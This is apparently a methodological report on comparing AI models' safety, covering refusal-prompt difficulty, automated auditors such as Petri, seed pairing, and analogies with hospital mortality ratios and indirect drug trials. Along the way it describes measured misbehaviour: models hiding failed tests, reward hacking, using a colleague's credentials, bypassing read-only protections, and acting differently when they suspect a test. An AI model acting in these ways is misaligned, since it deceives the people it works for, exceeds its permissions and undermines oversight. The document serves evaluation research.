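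They then tested five small open models from families that were not among the reference models. They compared each model's adaptive estimate with an estimate from the whole anchor bank. For refusal, the two differed by an average of 0.13 logits for models inside the reference range and 0.74 logits for those outside it. Only two of the five models were inside the range, and the other three were all safer than every reference model. Their estimates, in logits, before and after the search for new prompts were:

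| Model | Adaptive test | Whole bank | Adaptive test and new prompts | Whole bank and new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |

The new prompts made the biggest difference for Falcon-H1R, the model furthest outside the range, reducing the gap between its two estimates from 1.31 logits to 0.16. The change in the adaptive estimate is large in practical terms. On a prompt of difficulty 3, an estimate of 4.91 implies a safe response 87% of the time, while 3.12 implies 53%.

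The new prompts hardly helped for phi-4, whose two estimates were 0.57 logits apart before the search and 0.54 afterwards. The standard errors reported for the later estimates, 0.05 and 0.03, are far too small to account for the difference. They were calculated on the assumption that the Rasch model is right and the difficulties are exact. If phi-4's safety depends this much on which prompts the tester includes, a comparison with another model needs a wider margin of error than the one reported.

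It is also unclear how much of the fall in Falcon's estimated safety was a correction. The first estimate was probably too high, because the bank had few prompts hard enough for Falcon. But weaknesses peculiar to Falcon would also have lowered the later estimates, and there is no independent measure of its safety to check them against. The small changes for the two phi models suggest that the bias from such weaknesses is not always large.

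### Problems with the reference models

Two of the reference models show clearer signs of such weaknesses. The search had chosen prompts that each model handled safely about half the time, so the fitted Rasch model should have predicted a safe-response rate near 50%. For seven of the nine reference models, the average prediction on refusal prompts was between 47% and 63%, but it was 71% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Wang and colleagues treat these as cases that the Rasch model fits badly. The results are also consistent with the search having found prompts that were unusually effective against these two models.

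To test the Rasch model's assumption that all prompts have equal discrimination, the researchers hid a tenth of the results and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. The Rasch model did best in three categories. On refusal, a richer model that gave each prompt its own discrimination and a minimum rate of safe responses did about 5% better on a measure based on the likelihood of the hidden results. This doesn't settle which statistical model is right, because nine reference AI models are too few to estimate such properties well. Neither was accurate about individual prompts, with typical errors of about 25 percentage points in an AI model's rate of safe responses.

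The difficulties also depend on which reference models the tester uses. When the researchers removed one of the nine and refitted the rest, the difficulty of a refusal prompt typically moved by 0.115 logits, about three times as much as chance alone would produce. One shift in 20 was larger than 0.44 logits. The models' own estimates moved much less, by at most 0.034 logits for refusal, probably because errors in different prompts largely cancelled out.

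A bigger problem for comparing leading models is that all nine reference models are open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Even among the five small models in the second test, three were safer than all nine. A prompt that gets an unsafe response from a leading commercial model half the time may get one from these nine almost every time. If its difficulty were 7, there would be about a two in three chance that none of the reference models' 360 responses was safe. The tester would then know only that the prompt was very hard. Wang and colleagues drop such prompts, which could leave few or none for testing the safest models.

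Stronger reference models would fix this, but they would cost more to run. For each new model that falls outside the range, measuring 50 new prompts already takes 18,000 responses from the reference models. The stronger models would also have to respond to the old anchors to keep the old and new difficulties on one scale.

The search produces less varied attacks than humans do, because it can only combine requests and techniques from its lists. Testers could get more variety by using attacks from contests and measuring their difficulty in the same way. They would run each attack several times on a range of models, then estimate its difficulty, excluding responses from the model it was found on.

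## Automated auditors that hold a different conversation with each model

Testers can save an attack prompt and run it on other models, but they can't easily reuse a conversation, because each message responds to what one particular model has just said. Developers still compare models on conversations, and often have another AI model conduct them. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses the same list of starting instructions for every model, which makes the scenarios look identical, but the conversations that follow can be very different.

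### How Petri works

A Petri audit begins with a *seed*, a short instruction that describes a situation or behaviour to test. An *auditor* model reads the seed and plans a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor invents a user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and makes up the results when the target uses a tool. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A third model, the *judge*, scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri's current documentation, a conversation can last up to 30 turns by default, and the judge can score it from 1 to 10 on 38 built-in dimensions.

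In the first comparison, Anthropic ran 14 models on 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for overall misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5. Both scored about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst models scored above 0.4. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and added that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested, which complicated precise comparisons.

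Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had 181 seeds and a realism filter, which is another model that checks what the auditor is about to send and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Each target faced every seed twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, and three judges scored each target's 362 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. In May 2026 Anthropic released a third version and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

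Anthropic's system cards also report an internal automated audit that works similarly. The July 2026 card ranks Claude Opus 5 above Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on this audit, and the September card calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. The April card for Mythos Preview has a separate section that uses Petri for comparisons with other companies' models.

### What the developers say about comparing scores

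Anthropic says that Petri scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another. The absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of 100 seeds give a model a chance to deceive, and on those seeds one model averages 0.5 and another 0.25. Their overall scores are 0.10 and 0.05. Adding 100 seeds unrelated to deception lowers the scores to 0.05 and 0.025, but the first model's is still twice the second's.

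This reasoning applies only to models that faced the same seeds in the same version of the tool. A lower score in version 2 isn't necessarily a sign of a safer model, because the tool changed too. Anthropic rewrote the old seeds, added 70 new ones and introduced the filter, and these changes affected some models more than others. Signs that the target suspected a test fell most for recent Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggested that some had missed the planted temptations, which were less conspicuous in the more realistic audits.

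Two testers who both report a "Petri score" may have run different tests, because the filter is now off by default and users choose their own auditor. Meridian Labs suggests a companion tool, Bloom, for researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly. OpenAI's general warning against comparing scores from different system cards would also apply here.

Successive Claude models may also react differently to the audit itself. The latest card, for Mythos 5.2, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

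### Equal seeds, unequal conversations

Suppose an auditor starts from a seed instruction to find out whether a coding agent will hide a failed test from its user. One model reports the failure at once, so the auditor invents a deadline and an angry manager to make hiding it more attractive. Another model hides the failure in its first reply, and the auditor spends the remaining turns asking about it. By the fifth turn, the first model is under heavy pressure and the second is defending a lie, although the seed specified neither situation.

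In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as something the auditor and the target construct together, so they treat each pairing of the two as a separate condition in their analysis.

Conversations from one seed also vary when the target stays the same. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports five Petri runs on each of 16 scenarios, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target. The auditor improvised the files, the task and the amount of probing each time, and the researchers concluded that the five repeats were more like five different audits on a shared topic. They then gave the auditor a *blueprint*, a detailed plan that specified the system prompt, tools and workspace in advance. The repeats now had identical folders and similar files, although the target could still take different paths through them.

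Running many conversations averages out the differences that come from the auditor's improvisation, but not those that come from the target's replies.

### Why adjusting for the conversation can mislead

Sorting the conversations by content and comparing the models within each kind corrects for unequal difficulty when the testers chose the mix of scenarios. In an audit, the target's own behaviour helps to produce the mix, so the same correction can hide a real difference between models or even reverse it.

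In an invented example, an auditor tests two models, J and K, on 200 seeds, half of them weak and half strong. A model can misbehave only if the conversation reaches a temptation, such as an unguarded password. J usually steers the conversation elsewhere before that happens.

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from 100 weak seeds that reach the temptation | 0 | 80 |
| Conversations from 100 strong seeds that reach it | 40 | 80 |
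| Misbehaviour after reaching it, weak seeds | none reached it | 20% (16 cases) |
| Misbehaviour after reaching it, strong seeds | 60% (24 cases) | 60% (48 cases) |
| Misbehaviour in all 200 conversations | 12% | 32% |
| Misbehaviour in conversations that reached it | 24 of 40, or 60% | 64 of 160, or 40% |

J is clearly safer under this auditor, misbehaving in 12% of conversations against K's 32%. But a tester who compared only the conversations that reached the temptation would conclude that K was safer, because all of J's came from strong seeds. Comparing weak and strong seeds separately doesn't solve the problem, because on strong seeds both models misbehave in 60% of the conversations that reach the temptation, so they would look equally safe. J is safer because it seldom reaches the temptation, and a comparison limited to conversations that do reach it leaves this out.

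The usual rule in statistics is to adjust for variables that were fixed before a treatment began, but not for variables that the treatment affects. In an audit, the seed is fixed before the target's first reply, while the content of the conversation depends largely on which model is the target.

This leaves an estimand that needs no adjustment: how much a model misbehaves, on average, when this auditor starts from this seed. Let μ(m, s) be the average score that model m would get over many conversations that the auditor starts from seed s. The difference between J and K is then

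average over seeds of [μ(J, s) − μ(K, s)]

The definition includes everything the tester holds fixed, such as the auditor's instructions, the turn limit, the realism filter, the judge and the rule for rewinding. The auditor tends to rewind when the target resists, so a cautious target may face more attempts than a careless one, but the same rule applies to both.

An add-on called *Dish* runs Petri audits inside real coding products, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with each product's own system prompt and tools. If each model runs in its own company's product, the comparison is between products rather than models alone. Seeds can also favour one model, just as prompts chosen because they broke one model can favour another. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, but this could select for seeds that target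 those models' weaknesses.

### A different auditor can reverse the ranking

An estimand defined by one auditor may say little about another. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested eight models with their own auditor, which plays a persistent malicious user, and tested some of them with Petri as well. They scored each model by multiplying the share of tasks it didn't refuse by the average severity of what it then did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Severity here is the average of two judge ratings, one for how much the model helped and one for how much harm could follow. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

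| | Petri | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | 78.6% | 0% |
| Average severity when it didn't refuse | about 61 | 82.1 |
| Harm and risk score | 13.0 | 82.1 |

Haiku had the lowest score of the models tested with Petri, but the second highest of the eight tested with ANCHOR. Most of the increase came because Haiku refused less often. With Petri's refusal rate and ANCHOR's severity, its score would have been only about 18.

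The surrounding software and the tasks changed along with the auditor. Petri simulated the target's tools, while ANCHOR tested Haiku inside Claude Code. The tasks can't explain the gap, because Haiku scored only 1.5 to 12.9 when Song and Qi gave Petri ANCHOR's tasks, even with a stronger auditor model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the auditor from that of the software.

ANCHOR's score also doesn't reflect how long the auditor had to persist, so a model that gives in after 20 turns can get the same score as one that gives in after four. The auditor averaged 19.7 turns per task with Haiku and between 3.9 and 4.7 with the five open models.

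Much smaller changes to an auditor can also affect scores. Slater and colleagues used Petri to test for *reward hacking*, which in their study means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, as earlier researchers had recommended for realism. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, one target's average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on the 10-point scale and the other's fell from 3.9 to 1.8, so the target that had looked worse now looked better. Each average comes from only 20 audits, so this reversal could be chance, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

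The codebase's effect varied by target. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score to about a quarter for DeepSeek V4 Flash and more than tripled them for Grok 4.5. In another experiment, the auditor received transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. Reward hacking scores rose for every pairing, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract alone produced most of the increase.

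As with scorers, testers can use several auditors and check whether the models rank in the same order with each one. They should report each auditor's results separately, because an average can hide disagreement between auditors.

### When two companies test each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran an exercise in which they tested each other's models. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents for head-to-head comparisons, and Anthropic's *Petri* announcement says that it used them to look for reward hacking and whistleblowing. (Whistleblowing here means that a model reports apparent wrongdoing without being asked.)

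An exchange like this provides the overlap that separate system cards lack, but only if each company also runs its own models on the same test. If Anthropic audited only GPT models and OpenAI audited only Claude models, no model would be in both tests. With both companies' models in both tests, readers can see whether the results agree. Each company has probably refined its methods mostly on its own models, so agreement would be fairly strong evidence that the results are right, and disagreement would suggest that at least one test suits one company's models.

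Handing Petri to a nonprofit removes one reason for distrust, but the tool's results still depend on which model the person running it chooses as the auditor.

### Pairing by seed

When two models are tested on the same seeds, testers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each seed and average the differences. This is usually more precise than treating the two sets of scores as unrelated, because some seeds produce high scores for almost any model and the subtraction removes much of that shared variation.

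Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's scores across seeds, n the number of seeds, and ρ the correlation between the two models' scores on the same seed. If σ is the same for both models, the standard errors of the difference are

unpaired: √(2σ²/n)

paired: √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n)

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a correlation of 0.6 and 100 seeds, the standard error is √0.08, or 0.28, without pairing and √0.032, or 0.18, with it. A true difference of half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance in the unpaired analysis but fairly clear in the paired one. Without pairing, the testers would need 250 seeds per model for the same precision.

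The benefit of pairing depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the seed. If the auditor improvises a new situation each time, two conversations from the same seed have less in common, so the correlation between their scores (ρ) is lower and pairing helps less. Blueprints should raise ρ, and so should running each seed several times and averaging the scores.

### Seeds that belong together

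The formulas treat the differences on separate seeds as independent, but seeds often come in groups. If one model is unusually prone to flattery, it will score worse on most of the flattery seeds, so 100 such seeds mostly provide evidence about one weakness. *Clustered* standard errors account for this by treating groups, rather than individual seeds, as independent.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing suspect examples from training data would make a model safer. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a dataset and used Petri to audit the resulting models and the original. GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge. They used 100 seeds for each of 15 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy, so every comparison had 1,500 pairs.

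| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average concern score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.82 |
| Trained on the full dataset | 2.95 |
| Trained on a random half | 3.04 |
| Trained after an ordinary classifier removed examples | 2.94 |
| Trained after the researchers' own method removed examples | 2.91 |

Allowing for the 15 groups made the confidence intervals for the differences from the original model 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and all of them then included zero. For example, the original model and the one trained with the researchers' method differed by 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40. Among the reported comparisons between trained versions, only one interval still excluded zero. The researchers' method scored 0.12 lower than training on a random half, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01. They didn't claim that their method had any advantage over leaving the data alone.

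The correlation needed to cause such widening is small. With groups of n seeds and a correlation of r between differences in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 seeds per group, a correlation of only 0.06 gives a factor of 2.6, and 0.10 gives 3.3. The 1,500 pairs therefore carried about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. Likewise, the 1,086 scores for each model in Petri 2.0 come from 181 seeds. A third judge's score for the same conversation adds much less information than a new seed would.

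Clustering by failure mode gives wider intervals, which are appropriate for a claim about misbehaviour in general because the 15 failure modes are only a sample of the ways a model can misbehave. The narrower intervals without clustering are enough for a claim about the average over exactly these 15.

The results also depended on the turn limit. With 30 turns, the version trained on the full dataset scored 0.13 above the original, and the version trained on data filtered by the researchers' method scored 0.09 above it. With ten turns, the differences were 0.26 and 0.31. The ten-turn audits didn't cover all versions evenly, so Chen and colleagues conclude only that filtering showed no benefit in those audits.

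### Starting every model from the same recorded session

Testers can make conversations more alike by starting them the same way. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recorded sessions in which people had worked with a coding agent and cut each one partway through. An auditor then continued each session separately with three different models, for up to three exchanges, steering towards one of three situations. Covering every combination of session, model and situation took 900 audits. The judge read the recorded part for context but scored only what the new model did.

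| Situation | Behaviour counted | Cases per 100 sessions, lowest to highest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing files anyway | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A file is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

Each model was the worst in one situation, so an overall ranking would depend on the mix of situations. The evidence is stronger for some of these three results than for others. Kimi K3 had 31 cases, compared with 15 for the next model. DeepSeek used the colleague's login in at most five sessions where the model that did so least often did not, and there were no sessions where only that other model used it. A split at least as lopsided as five to none would happen by chance about one time in 16. The auditor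 and judge were also a DeepSeek model, which could have affected DeepSeek's results in either direction.

Fixed openings make it easy to change one thing at a time. Lim and Neo reran the read-only situation from the same 100 cuts, but added an explicit project rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. Since the openings were the same, this difference can't be explained by how the models had reached that point.

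The audits were also more realistic. A judge compared transcripts with other real sessions and picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, almost the same as for the original recordings (43%). It picked Petri audits built from scratch 29% of the time.

But fixed openings limit what a test can find. All 100 recordings were English-language sessions with Claude Code, and the researchers had excluded those with known misbehaviour. None of the three targets was a Claude model, so each was continuing another model's work and may have detected this. A Claude model added to the comparison would have a more familiar history than the other targets. Three exchanges may also be too few for some behaviour to appear, and in some of the login audits the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials.

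A fixed opening also removes the target's influence on the conversation up to that point. If testers started J and K at the temptation in the strong scenarios, both would misbehave 60% of the time, and J's habit of steering away would not affect the result. That is the right comparison for someone who plans to hand a model half-finished work, but the full audit, with misbehaviour rates of 12% and 32%, is more relevant to someone who will use the model from the first message.

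## Hospitals and drug trials with different patients

The same problem arose in medicine when people began comparing hospitals by their death rates, because a hospital with a high death rate may give poor care or may treat sicker patients. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) compares American hospitals that treated few heart attack patients, where 28.3% of those patients died within 30 days, with hospitals that treated many, where 12.4% did. But the patients at the low-volume hospitals were older (84 on average, against 78) and twice as likely to have had pneumonia. Among patients at the high-volume hospitals who were similar to those at the low-volume ones, 19.8% died. Nearly half of the gap therefore came from differences between the patients.

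### Direct and indirect standardisation

*Direct standardisation* applies each hospital's death rates to the same mix of patients. If 2% of a hospital's low-risk patients and 10% of its high-risk patients die, its standardised rate for an even mix of the two is 6%.

*Indirect standardisation* keeps each hospital's own mix of patients. Statisticians work out how many of those patients would have died at reference rates, usually the average rates across all hospitals, and divide the observed deaths by this expected number. The result is the *standardised mortality ratio*. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than expected.

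Shahian and Normand (2015) explain in *What is a performance outlier?* that the direct method estimates what would have happened if a reference population had gone to a given hospital. The indirect method estimates what would have happened if that hospital's patients had gone to an average hospital.

Published hospital ratings nearly always use the indirect method, because the direct one needs a death rate for every kind of patient at every hospital. Shahian and Normand give the example of emergency heart valve patients in their eighties with kidney failure and chronic liver disease. Most hospitals will not have treated such a patient.

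### Why the ratios don't rank hospitals

Suppose two hospitals both lose 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk ones, while the reference rates are 1% and 10%.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of low-risk patients | 80% | 20% |
| Observed death rate | 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6% | 0.4 + 8.0 = 8.4% |
| Expected at reference rates | 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8% | 0.2 + 8.0 = 8.2% |
| Standardised mortality ratio | 1.29 | 1.02 |
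| Directly standardised rate, even mix | 6% | 6% |

The two hospitals are equally good, since both have twice the reference death rate for low-risk patients and the reference rate for high-risk ones. But Hospital 1 appears to have 29% too many deaths and Hospital 2 only 2%. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is an average of 2 and 1, weighted by expected deaths, and low-risk patients account for 29% of expected deaths at Hospital 1 but 2% at Hospital 2.

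A hospital can have a lower death rate than another for every kind of patient and still have the worse ratio. For example, if Hospital 1 cut its death rates to 1.8% and 9.8%, its ratio would fall only to 1.21.

The ratios would be comparable if each hospital's rates were the same multiple of the reference rates for every kind of patient. A hospital with rates of 1.2% and 12% would have a ratio of 1.2 whatever its mix. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) traces warnings about the method to the statistician Yule, who wrote in 1934 that it "is not fully a method of standardization at all". The paper sets out five requirements for a fair measure, one of which is that a hospital's patient mix shouldn't affect its result. The ratio meets two of the five if the reference rates come from other hospitals, and none if they come from the hospitals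 being compared. In the second case, a hospital that treats nearly all the patients of one kind largely determines the reference rate for them, and more deaths among those patients can lower its ratio.

The error may be small when hospitals have similar patients. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, tested a new direct method on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. They predicted each patient's risk of death, sorted the patients into 20 bands of risk, and applied each hospital's death rates in those bands to the national mix. The results closely matched the ordinary ratios. The method resembles sorting scenarios by difficulty, and it is exact only if all the patients in a band have the same risk. Two companies' safety tests probably differ more than two English general hospitals do, so the close match is weak evidence that the error would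 be small for AI.

Statisticians can check whether two hospitals' patients are similar enough to compare the hospitals. Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, studied 4,393 heart bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those of the other 13 combined for a comparison, but some pairs of hospitals were not comparable with each other. A ratio can therefore support the claim that a hospital did worse than average with its own patients, but not necessarily that it did worse than another particular hospital.

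Paddock and colleagues studied Hospital Compare, a US government website that sorted hospitals into three tiers. For every hospital in the bottom tier, they found at least one in the middle tier whose performance was statistically indistinguishable. In a 2015 article replying to the study, Shahian and Normand saw no contradiction between this finding and the tiers, because the tiers compare each hospital with an average one and the study compared pairs of hospitals. Small samples also made the pairs hard to tell apart. But they thought the more basic mistake was comparing pairs by indirectly standardised results at all.

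### Weighting by the chance of receiving a case

With dozens of patient characteristics, there are too many kinds of patient to calculate a rate for each. Weighting gets around this by estimating a single number for each patient: the chance that someone with those characteristics would go to the hospital that treated them. Each patient then counts as one divided by that chance. Someone who had a 20% chance of going to Hospital 1, and did, counts as five patients, standing in for four similar ones who went elsewhere. (Statisticians call the chance a *propensity score*, which has nothing to do with an AI model's propensity.)

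Suppose each hospital in the table has 1,000 patients. A low-risk patient had an 80% chance of going to Hospital 1 and so has a weight of 1.25 there, while a high-risk patient had a 20% chance and has a weight of 5. The 800 low-risk patients count as 1,000, and so do the 200 high-risk ones. The 16 low-risk deaths count as 20 and the 20 high-risk deaths as 100, for a total of 120 weighted deaths among 2,000 weighted patients, or 6%. The same calculation for Hospital 2 gives 6%.

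One assumption is that patients with the same recorded characteristics are alike, on average, in everything else that affects their survival, whichever hospital they went to. If the frailest patients tend to go to Hospital 2 and frailty isn't recorded, Hospital 2 will look worse than it is, and no one will be able to detect the error from the data.

Weighting also requires overlap, which here means that every kind of patient had some chance of going to either hospital. A patient who had a 1% chance of going to their hospital gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual patients can determine the result. Even with the mild weights in the example, the 1,000 patients at Hospital 1 give an estimate only about as precise as 640 equally weighted patients would, by a standard approximation.

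In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) avoid huge weights by weighting each patient by the probability that they would have gone to the other hospital, which can't exceed 1. The result describes patients who might plausibly have gone to either hospital. This estimates a different quantity from the average over all patients, but it may be more useful because nobody needs to choose a hospital for patients who would only ever go to one.

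When developers run private tests, each scenario has no chance of going to the other developer's model. The tests can overlap only in the kinds of scenario they use, so any overlap depends on how well the testers label scenarios by kind.

### When one model never met some kinds of case

If a hospital has no patients of some kind, even the direct method can mislead. Nicholl and colleagues give an example in which Hospital 2 treats no children and has death rates 20% higher than Hospital 1's for everyone else:

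| | Children | Adults | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national patients | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Death rate at Hospital 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Death rate at Hospital 2 | no patients | 12% | 24% |

Multiplying the rates by the national shares gives 15% for Hospital 1 and 12% for Hospital 2, so Hospital 2 looks 20% better even though it is worse. Rescaling Hospital 2's shares to add up to 100% raises its rate to 16%, but this makes it look only 7% worse than Hospital 1, because Hospital 1's rate still includes children.

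The simplest remedy is to restrict the claim to the kinds of patients that both hospitals treated. Among adults and the elderly alone, the rate is 13.3% at Hospital 1 and 16% at Hospital 2, which correctly shows that Hospital 2's rate is 20% higher. However, this doesn't answer the original question, and when many characteristics are involved, it can be hard to explain plainly which patients the restricted result describes.

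Suppose we want to compare two AI models on a target mix of 70% chat scenarios and 30% agent tasks. Model L misbehaves in 10% of chat scenarios, and nobody has tested it on agent tasks. Model M misbehaves in 14% of chat scenarios and 34% of agent tasks, which averages to 20% over the whole mix. A restricted claim would be that L is safer in chat.

Testers who want a figure for the whole mix can extrapolate with a statistical model. If other AI models are typically one logit more likely to misbehave on agent tasks than in chat, L's predicted rate on agent tasks is 23%, and its overall rate is 14%. With a difference of two logits, the overall rate would be 20.5%, slightly worse than M's. The result depends on the assumed difference, which L's own data can't test. Shahian and Normand go further, saying that no extrapolation can reliably make up for missing data of this kind.

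Comparisons can also mislead when some hospitals have few patients. The statistical model behind the Hospital Compare ratings assumed that a hospital's death rate didn't depend on how many heart attack patients it treated. For hospitals that treated few, this assumption largely determined the estimate. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* reports that the model predicted a death rate of 23.1% for heart attack patients at low-volume hospitals, but 28.3% of them died.

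Bounds avoid the assumption by considering the best and worst possible results. L can't misbehave in fewer than 0% of agent tasks or more than 100%, so its overall rate lies between

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0% = 7%

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 100% = 37%

The bounds are 30 points apart because L is untested on 30% of the mix. Before allowing for sampling error, they would prove L safer than a model with an overall rate of 40%, but they don't show whether L is safer than M, whose overall rate of 20% falls between them. L is safer than M unless it misbehaves in more than 43% of agent tasks, and readers can judge how likely that is.

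*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) develops this approach for medical data. The bounds show which treatment is better if the measured difference is large enough relative to the share of patients without overlap. They still assume that there are no unmeasured differences. Without that assumption, worst-case bounds always include the possibility that the treatments do not differ. In the paper's simulations, when overlap was thin, treating the nearly empty groups as empty could give a narrower interval than relying on a few heavily weighted patients.

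Bounds are often too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were too wide. If model A was tested on half of the target mix and model B on the other half, with no kind of scenario in common, the bounds on the difference between the models are 100 points apart and can never rule out a tie.

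### Comparing two drugs through a placebo

Drug companies often test a new drug against a placebo but not against a rival's drug. It would be a mistake to compare the patients who took drug A in one trial with those who took drug B in another, because the patients may differ. Bucher and colleagues proposed a better method in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). They compare each drug with the placebo in its own trials, then compare the two differences:

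A versus B = (A versus placebo) − (B versus placebo)

Each difference on the right is between patients randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo. The paper tested the method on two treatments to prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio of 0.64. The indirect result suggests a larger benefit, but the two ratios are different measures and the discrepancy could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The paper recommended direct comparisons wherever possible.

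In AI testing, a reference model can take the place of the placebo:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A misbehaves in | 30% | not tested |
| Model B misbehaves in | not tested | 12% |
| Reference model misbehaves in | 40% | 10% |
| Log-odds relative to the reference | −0.44 | +0.20 |

A's adjusted difference from B is −0.44 − 0.20 = −0.65 logits (the terms are rounded), so A's adjusted odds of misbehaving are about half of B's. A therefore looks safer, although its raw rate is two and a half times B's. If the differences carry over, B would misbehave in 45% of set 1, compared with A's 30%, and A would misbehave in about 7% of set 2, compared with B's 12%.

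The calculation has to use a suitable scale. On set 1, A's misbehaviour rate is 10 percentage points lower than the reference model's. Subtracting 10 points from the reference model's rate on set 2 would imply that A never misbehaves there, which is hard to believe.

The adjusted difference also combines the sampling errors of four rates. If each model gives one independent response to each of 200 scenarios in each set, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.40 to 0.11 logits, so B could still be the safer model. With 500 scenarios in each set, the interval runs from −1.12 to −0.17. About 70% of the variance comes from set 2, where misbehaviour is rare.

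### Whether relative effects carry over

The method assumes that the difference between A and the reference model would be the same on set 2 as it was on set 1, and likewise for B. It doesn't require the sets to be equally hard. *Indirect Comparisons* examined 43 medical reviews that used such methods and found that only 26% explicitly stated the assumption.

This is close to the condition that makes hospital ratios comparable. If the reference rates in the hospital example serve as the placebo, the method finds Hospital 1 worse than Hospital 2 by 0.23 logits, although the two are identical. The same error would occur with AI models A and B if both were worse than the reference model only on mild scenarios, and one model's test set had more mild scenarios than the other's.

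Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013), in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, describe a striking failure with two treatments for rosacea, a skin condition. A trial that compared them directly favoured azelaic acid over metronidazole, with an odds ratio of 0.55. The indirect comparison gave 2.68, in favour of metronidazole. Patients on each drug did about as well in the placebo trials as in the direct trial. The placebo groups were what differed, with an event rate of 48% in the azelaic acid trials and 74% in the metronidazole trials. Adjusting for the placebo therefore introduced an error that a crude comparison of the treated patients would have avoided. (The direct trial may have been biased too, since the maker of the azelaic acid gel funded it.)

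Failures like this are a minority. *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* covered 112 sets of trials that allowed both direct and indirect comparisons, and the two disagreed significantly in 14%. Disagreement was more common when there were few trials and when the outcomes were subjective, so it may also be more common in AI tests that rely on a judge's opinion. Disagreement is also hard to predict. Xiong and colleagues had two assessors score how similar the trials were in 94 reviews, and the scores had no relation to whether the results agreed.

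AI testers can check the assumption more directly by running several reference models on both sets. A's raw log-odds of misbehaving are 1.15 higher than B's. Subtracting the extra difficulty of set 1, as measured by each reference model, gives a separate estimate of the difference between A and B:

| Reference model | Misbehaves in set 1 | Misbehaves in set 2 | Extra difficulty of set 1 | A minus B |
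|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 10% | 1.79 logits | −0.65 |
| S | 50% | 15% | 1.73 logits | −0.59 |
| T | 20% | 10% | 0.81 logits | +0.33 |

R and S indicate that A is safer, but T indicates the opposite. With 500 scenarios in each set, T's estimate of the extra difficulty differs from R's by nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Averaging the three estimates would hide this disagreement. The testers should find out why T does so well on set 1. If T's training data included those scenarios, the testers can drop T. If T comes from the same developer as A and shares much of A's training, T may be the best guide to how hard set 1 is for A.

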